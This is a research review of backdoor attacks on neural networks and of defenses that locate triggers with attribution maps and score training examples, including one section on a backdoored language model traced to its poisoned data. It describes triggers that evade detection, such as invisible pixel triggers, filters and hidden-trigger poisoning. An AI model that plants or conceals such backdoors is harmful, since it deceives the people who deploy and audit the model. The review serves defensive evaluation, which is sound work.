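Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) also found this weakness when they retested Februus on three trojaned networks in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*. Februus reduced the attack success rate to 0.49% on a traffic sign network and 3.48% on a face recognition network, but only to 92.83% on a second face recognition network. They attribute the failure to Grad-CAM. The trigger on that network was a fairly large square, and when the heatmap covered only part of it, the rest still activated the trojan, as with the four-pixel toy trigger.

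Februus has similar trouble when a picture contains several copies of a trigger. With two copies, 28.5% of attacks still worked after Februus, and with three, 50.9% did. Doan and colleagues had reported only 0.32% for a trigger made of multiple pieces, but removing one piece may disable a trigger whose pieces work together, while each copy of a complete trigger can work alone.

Zhou and colleagues compared Februus with their own method, but their version of Februus may not have been good. It lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs from 99.97% to 77.02%, whereas Doan and colleagues tuned theirs to lose less than 2%. The threshold or the painting network probably explains some of the gap between the two papers. Even so, Februus is less attractive than its original results suggest, because it needs careful tuning for a trigger of unknown size.

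Their alternative uses Grad-CAM only to save time. It takes the part of the heatmap above 0.7, draws a box around it, enlarges the box somewhat and searches inside for the smallest rectangle that acts like a trigger. Each candidate rectangle gets the score

fitness = 1000·flag + 1000·flips − s²/S

Here flag is 1 if covering the rectangle changes the network's prediction, and 0 otherwise. Flips is the share of 10 clean images that switch to the incoming image's predicted class when the rectangle is pasted onto them. The last term penalizes size, with s the area of the rectangle and S the area of the image. On a 224×224 image, the penalty is about 3 points for a 20×20 rectangle and 1,993 points for a 100×100 rectangle, which almost cancels the maximum of 2,000 from the other two terms.

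The search is evolutionary and starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by its position, height and width. In every generation, it alters each rectangle by adding 0.3 times the difference between two others, mixes the altered version with the original, and keeps whichever scores higher. It runs for at most 100 generations. If the highest-scoring rectangle changes more than half of the predictions on a set of clean images, the method flags the input.

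The score combines occlusion (flag) with SentiNet's pasting test (flips), which helps with repeated triggers. Covering one of two copies may not change the prediction, so flag can be 0, but pasting that copy onto clean images still flips their predictions. No attack with two or three copies got past the method in the tests. With a single trigger, between 0% and 0.72% of attacks succeeded, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three networks. Each score takes 11 runs of the network, so a full search could need about 44,000 runs for one image, although one plotted example converged after 11 generations.

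A precise cutout of the trigger can also be used to train the network to ignore it. Zhou and colleagues pasted the extracted trigger onto two clean images per class, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained each network, which reduced the attack success rate to 0 on all three. A run-time defense can therefore reveal a trigger that the defenders had never seen, but only after the attacker has used it.

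### Looking for unusual attributions

All of these methods work best on compact patches. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to cover other triggers with MISA, a defense that changes both the attribution method and the layer it explains. MISA uses DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values and gives much finer maps than Grad-CAM. It first checks whether an image's attribution map looks unusual, using a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns the range of normal examples and flags whatever falls outside it. The defender trains the SVM on maps of clean images, so it requires no example of a trigger.

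If the SVM flags a map, MISA extracts the features whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the map's average. It pastes them onto 100 clean images from other classes and raises an alarm if at least half of the images switch to the suspect class. MISA does this first with pixels. If that raises no alarm, it repeats the procedure on the network's internal layers, one after another, pasting activations instead of pixels.

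The unusual maps were weak evidence of a trigger by themselves. The SVM flagged nearly all triggered images but also about 70% of clean ones, partly because Kiourti and colleagues set it to treat up to 70% of clean maps as outliers so that it wouldn't miss subtle triggers. The pasting test then cut false alarms to between 0.5% and 27%, depending on the dataset. When they skipped the SVM on 23 traffic sign networks and pasted the bright features of every image, detection rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. So MISA, too, relies mainly on the pasting test to distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

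Attribution did help, though. An SVM trained on raw images instead of attribution maps flagged every clean image. The choice of attribution method also mattered. On one traffic sign network with a square trigger, replacing DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM and dropping the SVM lowered detection from 100% to 70.7%. This result comes from a single network, but it is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' complaint that Grad-CAM cuts out triggers imprecisely.

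The most informative result is the comparison between pixels and internal layers, which covers several kinds of trigger that the Grad-CAM defenses leave out.

| Trigger | Caught using pixels | Caught using internal layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Pixels spread over the image | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Instagram-style filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
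| Smooth, faint pattern | 0.0% | 98.8% |

Attribution maps over pixels were almost useless against triggers that were filters or smooth patterns. The maps may have looked normal, or the pasting step may have failed, because copying the brightest few percent of a filter onto another picture doesn't reproduce the filter. Either way, the usual recipe of finding the bright part and cutting it out doesn't work against a trigger with no bright part.

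Using internal layers fixes most of this but has drawbacks. An alarm from a deep layer doesn't show what the trigger looks like, because internal activations are not an image. Some layers also detect almost nothing. In the traffic sign networks, layer 12 caught 98.9% of triggered images and layer 20 caught 0.2%. False alarms also increase. On networks with no trojan, MISA flagged 2.8% of images when it used pixels and 14.7% when it used internal layers.

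Across all tested networks with fixed triggers, MISA detected 97% of triggered images and flagged 15.5% of clean ones. It took between 93 and 290 milliseconds per image, about 91 times as long as classification alone.

### What an alarm means when triggers are rare

In these experiments, triggered images were often about as common as clean ones. In use they would be rare, which changes what an alarm is worth. Suppose that one input in 10,000 has a trigger, and take SentiNet's best published rates, 99.2% for true positives and 0.3% for false positives. Among a million inputs, 100 have the trigger and SentiNet catches about 99 of them. It also flags 0.3% of the other 999,900, which is about 3,000. An alarm is therefore real with probability

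99.2 / (99.2 + 2,999.7) ≈ 3.2%

or about one time in 31. The other published rates give much worse odds.

| Defense and test | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, faces | 99 | 3,000 | 3.2% |
| SentiNet, road signs | 85 | 131,000 | 0.06% |
| MISA, fixed triggers | 97 | 155,000 | 0.06% |

Even the 3.2% is uncertain, because the 0.3% false alarm rate comes from a single false alarm in 400 clean photographs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.006% to 1.4%, so the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from under 1% to around 60%. Researchers would need tens of thousands of clean images to measure a false alarm rate low enough to be useful when attacks are this rare.

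Accounting for how rare triggers are can also change which defense looks better. Kiourti and colleagues compared MISA with STRIP, which uses no attribution and instead blends the incoming image with clean ones to check whether the prediction stays the same unusually often. On CIFAR-10 with fixed triggers, MISA caught 98.6% of triggered images and STRIP 87.8%, but MISA's false alarm rate was 15% and STRIP's was 3%. If one image in 10,000 had a trigger, an alarm from STRIP would be more than four times as likely to be real as one from MISA. On traffic signs, however, STRIP caught only 26% of triggered images.

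Februus raises no alarms, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which matters more when triggers are rare. On German traffic signs, clean accuracy fell by 1.65 percentage points, or about 16,500 extra errors per million inputs, to prevent 100 attacks. On faces, it fell by 0.07 points, or about 700 extra errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of an attack could easily be worse than a hundred random mistakes about parking signs. For a system that sees the same object in many video frames, a few bad frames may not matter at all.

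### Heatmaps printed in attack and defense papers

Many papers on trojans include a few heatmaps as illustrations without building a filter on them. Heatmaps for visible patches tend to look convincing. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows 16 Grad-CAM heatmaps for traffic sign classifiers, varying the network (trojaned or not), the input and the class explained. The trojaned network's heatmap for the target class highlights the trigger when it is present and shows little response on a clean image.

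Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, did something similar with chest radiographs. They trained a network to recognize 14 diseases, with a small group of black pixels as the trigger. Their figure follows one radiograph through three stages of training. The heatmap centers on the lungs when there is no trigger, but shifts toward the breastbone when the trigger is placed there, in the middle of the image. A map from a middle layer locates the trigger more precisely than one from the last layer, probably because a few black pixels are a simple feature that early layers can detect.

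Figures like these show that a heatmap can land on a trigger, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Even if heatmaps succeeded on three images drawn at random, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, and authors rarely choose their illustrations at random. The reader also knows where the trigger is, because Nwadike and colleagues circle it in red. A radiologist would not have that circle and would have to decide whether brightness over the breastbone was a reasonable basis for the diagnosis. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine triggers placed where a real sign of disease might appear.

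Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found a case where the heatmaps often fail. They used a hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned training images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The attacker alters images of the target class very slightly, so that the network's internal features for them resemble those of a source-class image with the trigger. After training, the network responds to the trigger itself.

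Researchers made a heatmap for each attacked image, then placed a black square the size of the trigger on the image at the heatmap's brightest point. If that point was on the trigger, the attack should have failed. They tested three convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers until recently, and three vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another using a mechanism called attention.

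| Network | Type | Attack success rate before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CNN | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9% | 31.0% |

Blocking hardly affected the attacks on CNNs but defeated most of those on transformers. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, and they report as evidence that none of the three attribution methods they tried on ResNet18, including Grad-CAM, helped. However, they used a different method on the transformers, GradRollout, which combines attention weights with gradients. The architecture may well be the cause, but because they tested no method on both kinds of network, this experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of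 the attribution method.

The test is also strict because only the brightest point counts. In one of their ResNet50 examples, the trigger has some weight in the heatmap, but the object has more, so the black square goes on the object. The object may contribute to the prediction, since each attack was built around one source class. SentiNet keeps every pixel above 15% of the maximum, so it might include the trigger here, but its pasting test could then fail for the reason given above.

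Faint triggers are even harder to find with heatmaps. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, describe a trigger that changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. They report that neither people nor detection tools find it. The trojan is an extra branch that carries information from the input around the convolutional layers and adds it just before the final classification.

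A Grad-CAM heatmap of the last convolutional layer should miss this trigger. In this network, each class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the activation maps Aᵏ, plus whatever the branch adds. The gradient with respect to Aᵏ is therefore constant, so Grad-CAM's weights wₖ are the same with and without the trigger. The maps Aᵏ barely change either, because the pixels barely change. The clean and triggered images should therefore have nearly identical heatmaps for any given class, even though the network labels them differently.

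An attacker who controls training can also make a network's attribution maps misleading, but when Doan and colleagues tried this, the trojan became less effective.

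## Localization benchmarks that use the trigger as ground truth

Researchers measure how often attribution maps highlight a trigger by stamping it onto many images, computing a map of each image for the target class, and comparing each map with the stamped area.

### Seven methods on 36 trojaned networks

Lin and colleagues trained trojans into 36 ImageNet classifiers that used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Eighteen of the networks had a single target class, and their trigger was a gray square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other 18 had eight target classes each, with small triggers that differed in texture, color or shape.

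They tested the input gradient, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and three related methods. Guided backpropagation is a version of the input gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. Feature ablation is occlusion with a fixed grid of blocks. To turn each heatmap into a region, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector over the heatmap and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed every edge. They scored the rectangles on 100 test images in three ways:

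- **Intersection over union** (overlap) is the area shared by the rectangle and the true trigger, divided by the area that the two cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete miss.
- **Recovering rate** is the share of images that get their correct label back when the original pixels replace everything inside the rectangle.
- **Recovering difference** is the number of pixels that still differ from the clean image after this repair, divided by roughly the number of pixels in the image. Lower is better.

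Overlap and recovery can disagree sharply, as three of the Grad-CAM results show.

| Network | Trigger in the corner | Overlap | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40×40 pixels | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 40×40 pixels | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 20×20 pixels | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The first and third rows have almost the same overlap for opposite reasons. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's rectangle covered the whole trigger and a lot of background. For example, a 50×50 rectangle around a 20×20 trigger has an overlap of 400/2,500, or 0.16, and repairing the area in the rectangle removes the trigger completely. On VGG-16, the rectangle covered only a small part of the trigger. A 16×16 rectangle inside a 40×40 trigger also has an overlap of 0.16 (256/1,600), but repairing that area leaves most of the trigger in place.

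Resolution probably explains part of the difference between the networks. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14×14 grid, compared with 7×7 for ResNet-50, so its bright spots can be smaller. Averaged over the 12 networks of each type, Grad-CAM's overlap was about the same on both (0.32 on VGG-16 and 0.33 on ResNet-50), but its recovering rate was 0.56 on VGG-16 and 0.89 on ResNet-50. The recovering rate matters more for a defense that erases the bright region, as Februus does.

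### Does LIME uncover the whole trigger?

The abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper states that six of the seven methods fail to highlight the trigger completely and that only one can uncover all of it. That method is LIME. Their detailed results support a weaker claim. These are the averages over all 36 networks:

| Method | Overlap | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 |
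| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.89 |

LIME had the best recovering rate, alone or tied, on 22 of the 36 networks, but the best overlap on only two, because its rectangles usually contained a lot besides the trigger. It also recovered larger triggers less well. For the gray squares, its average recovering rate was 0.94 at 20 pixels, 0.84 at 40 and 0.67 at 60.

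The recovery scores also favor large regions. Restoring original pixels where there was no trigger changes nothing, so a rectangle around the entire image would have a recovering difference of 0 and restore every label that the network gets right on clean images. The way Lin and colleagues draw rectangles makes this worse. Suppose a heatmap marks a 20×20 trigger in the corner perfectly but also has one stray speck 100 pixels above and 100 pixels to the left of it. The rectangle must grow to about 120×120 pixels to enclose both. The overlap falls from 1 to 0.03, while recovery is still perfect. A method with scattered maps can therefore score poorly on overlap but well on recovery.

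Recovering difference is also hard to compare across trigger sizes. A larger trigger has more pixels to miss, so the score would rise even if each method missed the same share of every trigger. Lin and colleagues found that the score increases with trigger size and concluded that the methods are ineffective on large triggers, but the fall in LIME's recovering rate is better evidence for that conclusion.

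Some of the figures are also questionable. All seven recovering rates are multiples of 1/4 for one VGG-16 network and multiples of 1/7 for one ResNet-50 network, which suggests that those rows were computed from four and seven images, respectively, instead of 100.

Trigger position mattered for methods that cover the image in fixed steps. With a 60-pixel trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's overlap was 0.54 with the trigger in the corner and 0.10 with it placed at random. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to covers that may not line up with a randomly placed trigger. They used default settings throughout, so a different cover size or step might have worked better, although an investigator wouldn't know which to choose.

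### Changing the scoring changes the ranking

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies three flaws in this scoring. Lin and colleagues took absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not others. They kept every pixel above a fixed brightness, which can select many more pixels from one heatmap than from another. They also scored the rectangle around the highlighted pixels instead of the pixels themselves. Ya and colleagues' standardized version takes absolute values for every method, keeps as many pixels as the trigger contains, and compares those pixels directly with the trigger.

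Ya and colleagues applied both the original and the standardized scoring to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs (GTSRB), with four triggers for each dataset. For a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's overlap was 0.002 with the original scoring and 0.979 with the standardized one. A rectangle around the whole image would have scored higher than 0.002, so the fixed threshold must usually have produced a rectangle that missed the trigger, or no rectangle. LIME's average rank on CIFAR-10 went from 6.25 out of 7 to first. Ya and colleagues say the threshold has the largest effect of the three flaws.

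When the highlighted region and the trigger are the same size, overlap has a simple meaning. If the map finds a share r of the trigger, then

overlap = r / (2 − r)

so a map that finds half the trigger has an overlap of 1/3. LIME's 0.979 means that it found about 99% of the trigger. The input gradient's 0.212 on the same networks means about 35%.

Grad-CAM came last under the standardized scoring, with overlaps of at most 0.012, partly because the triggers tested were small. A smooth blob may be centered close to a tiny square, yet its few brightest pixels can easily all fall beside it. The defenses that use Grad-CAM keep a much larger region. LIME probably benefits from triggers with sharp edges, because software that divides a picture into segments tends to cut along those edges. An edge detector run on the image would also outline such a square without using the network, a comparison that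 *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* makes.

In the standardized results, the input gradient and guided backpropagation have identical overlaps, to three decimals, in all eight settings. They are different methods, so the code may have computed the same map twice.

### Restoring clean pixels in BackX

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, also repairs triggered images with clean pixels, but it does so pixel by pixel. They designed it around four criteria:

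1. The network stays the same throughout, which rules out retraining it.
2. The test images stay close to the training data, which rules out blanking pixels.
3. The experimenter can verify the correct attribution.
4. The score responds to changes in individual pixels, not just in the total over a region.

Starting with a triggered image x', BackX selects the k% of pixels that an attribution method scores highest and replaces them with pixels from the clean image x. If S is 1 at the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, the repaired image is

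x̂ = (1 − S)·x' + S·x

Yang and colleagues increase k and plot how quickly the attack success rate falls. Their second measure is trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are selected. It doesn't require running the network on a repaired image, so unnatural inputs aren't a concern, but it treats all trigger pixels as equally important.

The third measure, fractional logit change, uses the network's raw class scores, called logits. Let D be how much of the trigger's effect on the target class remains after the repair, and U how much of the true class's lost score has returned:

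D = [f_target(x̂) − f_target(x)] / [f_target(x') − f_target(x)]

U = [f_true(x̂) − f_true(x')] / [f_true(x) − f_true(x')]

The measure is the average of U² + (1 − D)², which is 0 before any repair and 2 when the clean image is fully restored. Suppose the trigger raises the target score from 2 to 12 and lowers the true class's score from 10 to 5, and a partial repair brings the target score down to 4 and the true class's score up to 7. Then D = (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.2 and U = (7 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.4, so the result is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Most of this value comes from suppressing the target class. Yang and colleagues include U because some pixel changes can push the network away from the target class without restoring the correct answer, much as an adversarial attack would.

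The study used two kinds of trigger, a watermark blended into part of the image at various strengths and the invisible, image-specific noise of Li and colleagues. The trojans worked on nearly every triggered image in the main tests, so the trigger is more reliable as ground truth than in some of the earlier networks. In one of Lin and colleagues' AlexNet models with eight target classes, the triggers worked only 36% of the time.

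### Signed and absolute scores

BackX covers nine methods. Two are based on activation maps (Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which adds gradients of the network's bias terms). Three are gradient methods: the input gradient, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The other four are integrated gradients and variants with different baselines or paths. Before comparing the methods, Yang and colleagues checked whether to rank pixels by signed score or absolute value.

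The sign of an input gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the target score, not how much the pixel contributed. If a trojan responds to a dark pixel, brightening that pixel lowers the score, so its gradient is negative. If a two-pixel trigger has gradients of 0.8 and −0.9, and the largest background gradient is 0.2, the top two pixels by signed score are one trigger pixel and one background pixel, so recall is 1/2. Ranking by absolute value selects both trigger pixels, so recall is 1.

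Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the sign of its score shows whether the pixel counted for or against the target class. Suppose it gives the two trigger pixels scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and gives a pixel on the stop sign −0.7 because that pixel is evidence against the target class. Ranking pixels by signed score now gives a recall of 1, while ranking them by absolute value gives 1/2. If the same rule were applied to both methods, the choice of rule would therefore determine which method scored higher.

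In Yang and colleagues' tests, taking the absolute value of attribution scores helped the gradient methods on all three datasets and made little difference to Grad-CAM. They used absolute values for the gradient methods and signed scores for the rest. Ya and colleagues applied absolute values to every method to try to make the comparison fair. There are good arguments for both policies, but because they differ, results from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

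Methods based on activation maps did better when explaining the class probability, while integrated gradients and its variants did better when explaining the logit. This gap narrowed as the number of classes increased.

### Results and advice for defense

On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, gradient and integration methods generally beat activation-map methods. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods on GTSRB, but integration methods were more consistent across datasets. Every method was better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's. Guided Grad-CAM improved on plain Grad-CAM everywhere. Lin and colleagues also found that it did better, with overlaps 73% higher on average.

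Fine-grained methods did well when the trigger was image-specific noise, and even Grad-CAM was competitive. These results are weaker evidence of localization than they seem because such noise is fragile. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of that test because replacing random pixels was enough to disable the trigger. A method that lowers the attack success rate has located a trigger only if it lowers the rate faster than random selection does.

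Their most surprising result is that trigger recall did not rise with the watermark's visibility. The attack also sometimes survived repair more often when the trigger was more visible. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network doesn't need to tune its weights finely to it. Redundancy would also explain both findings, since a bold watermark, like the four-pixel toy trigger, may work even when only some of its pixels are present.

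For defense, Yang and colleagues recommend fine-grained methods based on perturbation, despite the computation they require, and Guided Grad-CAM over plain Grad-CAM. The first recommendation presumably refers to SmoothGrad and to AGI, an integration method that uses adversarial examples, since both compute gradients on altered inputs and were the best at finding important pixels. BackX did not test occlusion, LIME or Shapley-value methods, which Yang and colleagues excluded because of the computation involved and earlier reports that such methods are unreliable, so it doesn't show whether LIME's lead in the other two benchmarks would hold up. In Lin and colleagues' tests, feature ablation, another perturbation method, took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

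### Is the stamped area the right answer?

All of these scores are computed with the stamped area as the correct answer. This is partly justified, because the clean and triggered images differ only inside that area, so whatever changed the label must be there. A map that highlights the background instead has missed it.

The network may not use every pixel the attacker stamped. Ya and colleagues point out that if a network has learned only one part of a trigger, a map that marks only that part is accurate but still gets a low overlap score. In the toy trigger with four pixels, any two of which are enough to fire the trojan, a map could defensibly mark two pixels, three (the number an investigator must remove to stop the trojan) or four (the number the attacker stamped).

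Real trojans show signs of the same thing. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *TROJANZOO*, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, that a single-pixel trigger works about as well as a larger one for most attacks. With the standard data-poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, the single pixel succeeded 95% of the time. A network trained on a bigger patch therefore need not use all of it. When they planted a nine-pixel trigger with the same attack and ran Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, the recovered trigger had a total mask weight of 4.98 and an overlap of 0.55 with the original. Five pixels, all inside the nine, would give nearly the same numbers (5/9 ≈ 0.56).

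Ya and colleagues also object that quite different patterns can activate the trojan. They generated 1,000 candidate triggers for each trojaned network and found many that were far from the original trigger's position yet forced the target class more strongly. When they stamped some of these onto images and repeated the benchmark, the ranking changed. LIME's overlap fell from close to 1 for the original triggers to between 0.07 and 0.34.

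This second objection seems weaker to me than the first.

Finding another pattern that works doesn't change what caused the error on an image stamped with the original one. LIME's segments may also have fit the synthesized triggers badly because those triggers had irregular shapes.

To fix this, Ya and colleagues train networks to respond only to the intended trigger. In each round of training, they search for the patch that most strongly forces the target class while overlapping little with the original trigger. They then train the network to label images with that patch correctly. On CIFAR-10, the share of working alternative triggers that overlapped substantially with the original rose from 42% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on GTSRB. They argue that this loss is harmless because nobody will deploy these networks.

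The table shows each method's average rank on GTSRB, where 1 is best.

| Method | Original scoring | Standardized scoring | Standardized, synthesized triggers | Standardized, restricted trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.75 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
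| Occlusion | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| LIME | 6.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Once the scoring was standardized, restricting the trojan barely changed the ranking. The top three methods stayed in the same order, on CIFAR-10 as well. Standardizing the scoring had a far larger effect than restricting the trojan. Ya and colleagues take the agreement between datasets as a sign that their benchmark is faithful, but a biased benchmark can also produce consistent results. Their restricted networks are also less like the ones an investigator would encounter, since an attacker has no reason to stop other patterns from activating the trojan.

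A fairer test would check whether a map's few brightest pixels fall inside the stamped area, without requiring the map to fill it. This test would accept a map that highlights only half of a sticker and reject one that highlights something elsewhere in the image.

Pang and colleagues measured how much a heatmap changes when the trigger is added, which doesn't require a mask. Across 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the trojaned network's heatmap for the target class changed by 8.52% on average, compared with 0.63% for its heatmap of the original class and 0.12% for a clean network's heatmap of the target class. The trigger clearly affects the map, but this doesn't establish that the map highlights the trigger, and the comparison requires a clean copy of the same picture.

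### Tracing a trojan to its training data

Two benchmarks from 2026 use planted trojans to test attribution methods that score training examples instead of pixels, with the poisoned examples as the correct answer. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using a different 3×3 pattern for each class and relabeling each image as the next class. Given a triggered test image, its method, InfoLoss, retrieved the relevant poisoned examples almost perfectly. Representation similarity, which looks for training images that produce similar internal activations, was statistically tied with InfoLoss on the rank of the first correct example.

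The simple method of representation similarity failed on a harder trojan in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). The language model misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in a certain kind of prompt, and its training data also included harmless examples with the trigger. Representation similarity selected those harmless examples about twice as often as random selection did, apparently because it matched the trigger and ignored the rest of the condition. TracIn, which compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the behavior under investigation, worked better. Its area under the precision-recall curve for ranking the poisoned examples (where 1 is perfect) was 0.87 when the researchers defined the behavior by the logit of the answer, but only 0.48 when they used the loss on the whole response.

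They also tested whether the highlighted examples had caused the behavior, much as Lin and colleagues did by restoring pixels. Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy.

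## The ImageNet trojan benchmark and its human competition

The localization benchmarks rank attribution methods against one another, so even the top method might be no better than a much simpler one. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by Stephen Casper of MIT and six coauthors, adds a comparison with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. The researchers also tested whether people could identify triggers they had never seen by using tools that generate images instead of heatmaps.

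### Twelve trojans in one classifier

The researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier by training it for two more passes through a poisoned copy of the training set. Four triggers are patches, 64 pixels wide. Four are styles, which the researchers applied with style transfer, a technique that gives a photograph the texture of another image. The last four are natural objects, which the researchers planted by relabeling photographs, much as Wenger and colleagues did. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one source class. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report these attack success rates:

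| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
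| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The natural-object trojans are much weaker than the others. The 2023 paper states that all but one of them worked on at least 40% of images, but by these figures only the donut did. Casper gave two reasons for the weakness in a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan: the object detector that chose which photographs to relabel made mistakes, and a fork can appear in many shapes, positions and orientations.

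The researchers poisoned about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. They varied the patches' colors and positions and blurred their borders, so that the network wouldn't simply learn to respond to sharp edges.

### Attribution maps against an edge detector

The attribution test used only the patch trojans, because a patch has a known outline to compare with a map. The researchers stamped patches onto 100 images from classes other than the target class. They then used 16 methods from the Captum software library to make attribution maps for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. The paper's appendix names 15 of the 16 methods, including Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM, so the results don't directly apply to Grad-CAM-based defenses such as SentiNet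 and Februus.

The score was the Pearson correlation, pixel by pixel, between the map and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A patch 64 pixels wide fills 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, or 8.2%. Suppose a map marks part of the patch and nothing else. If p is the share of the image that the patch fills and q is the share that the map marks, the correlation is

r = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

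For a map that marks exactly half the patch, q is 4.1% and r is about 0.69. Other simple maps would score as follows.

| What the map marks | Correlation with the mask |
|---|---|
| The whole patch | 1 |
| Half of the patch | 0.69 |
| The patch and an object of the same size | 0.67 |
| The patch and an object four times its size | 0.36 |
| A random tenth of the patch's pixels | 0.30 |
| The whole patch, half at +1 and half at −1 | 0 |

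Maps that fill the patch solidly score higher. A person would probably find the trigger at once from a map with a tenth of the patch's pixels lit and the rest of the image dark, but that map scores lower than one that highlights both the patch and a large irrelevant object. The last row shows the problem of signed scores, which BackX and the benchmark of Ya and colleagues handled differently. Map values in this test could range from −1 to 1, so a method could find every trigger pixel and still score 0 because it gave them mixed signs.

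Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The input gradient, feature ablation, LIME, Shapley value sampling and feature permutation (which swaps part of an image with the same part of another image) beat it modestly on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. The sign of the attribution values may explain part of this pattern, since Captum's input gradient method returns absolute values by default and its integrated gradients method returns signed values.

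The web page for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* describes a different score, the average distance between the map and the mask. That score favors nearly empty maps. A blank map is wrong only on the patch, so its average distance is 0.082, while a map that marks the patch perfectly but averages 0.1 everywhere else has a distance of 0.092. Occlusion stood out by this measure too, so its lead probably doesn't depend on using correlation as the score.

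### What the edge detector shows

An edge detector produces the same outlines for an image regardless of the network or the class being explained. It can score well on this benchmark only because a colorful sticker contains many edges. If an attribution method consistently beats it, the method's maps must contain more than edges, most likely information about the network.

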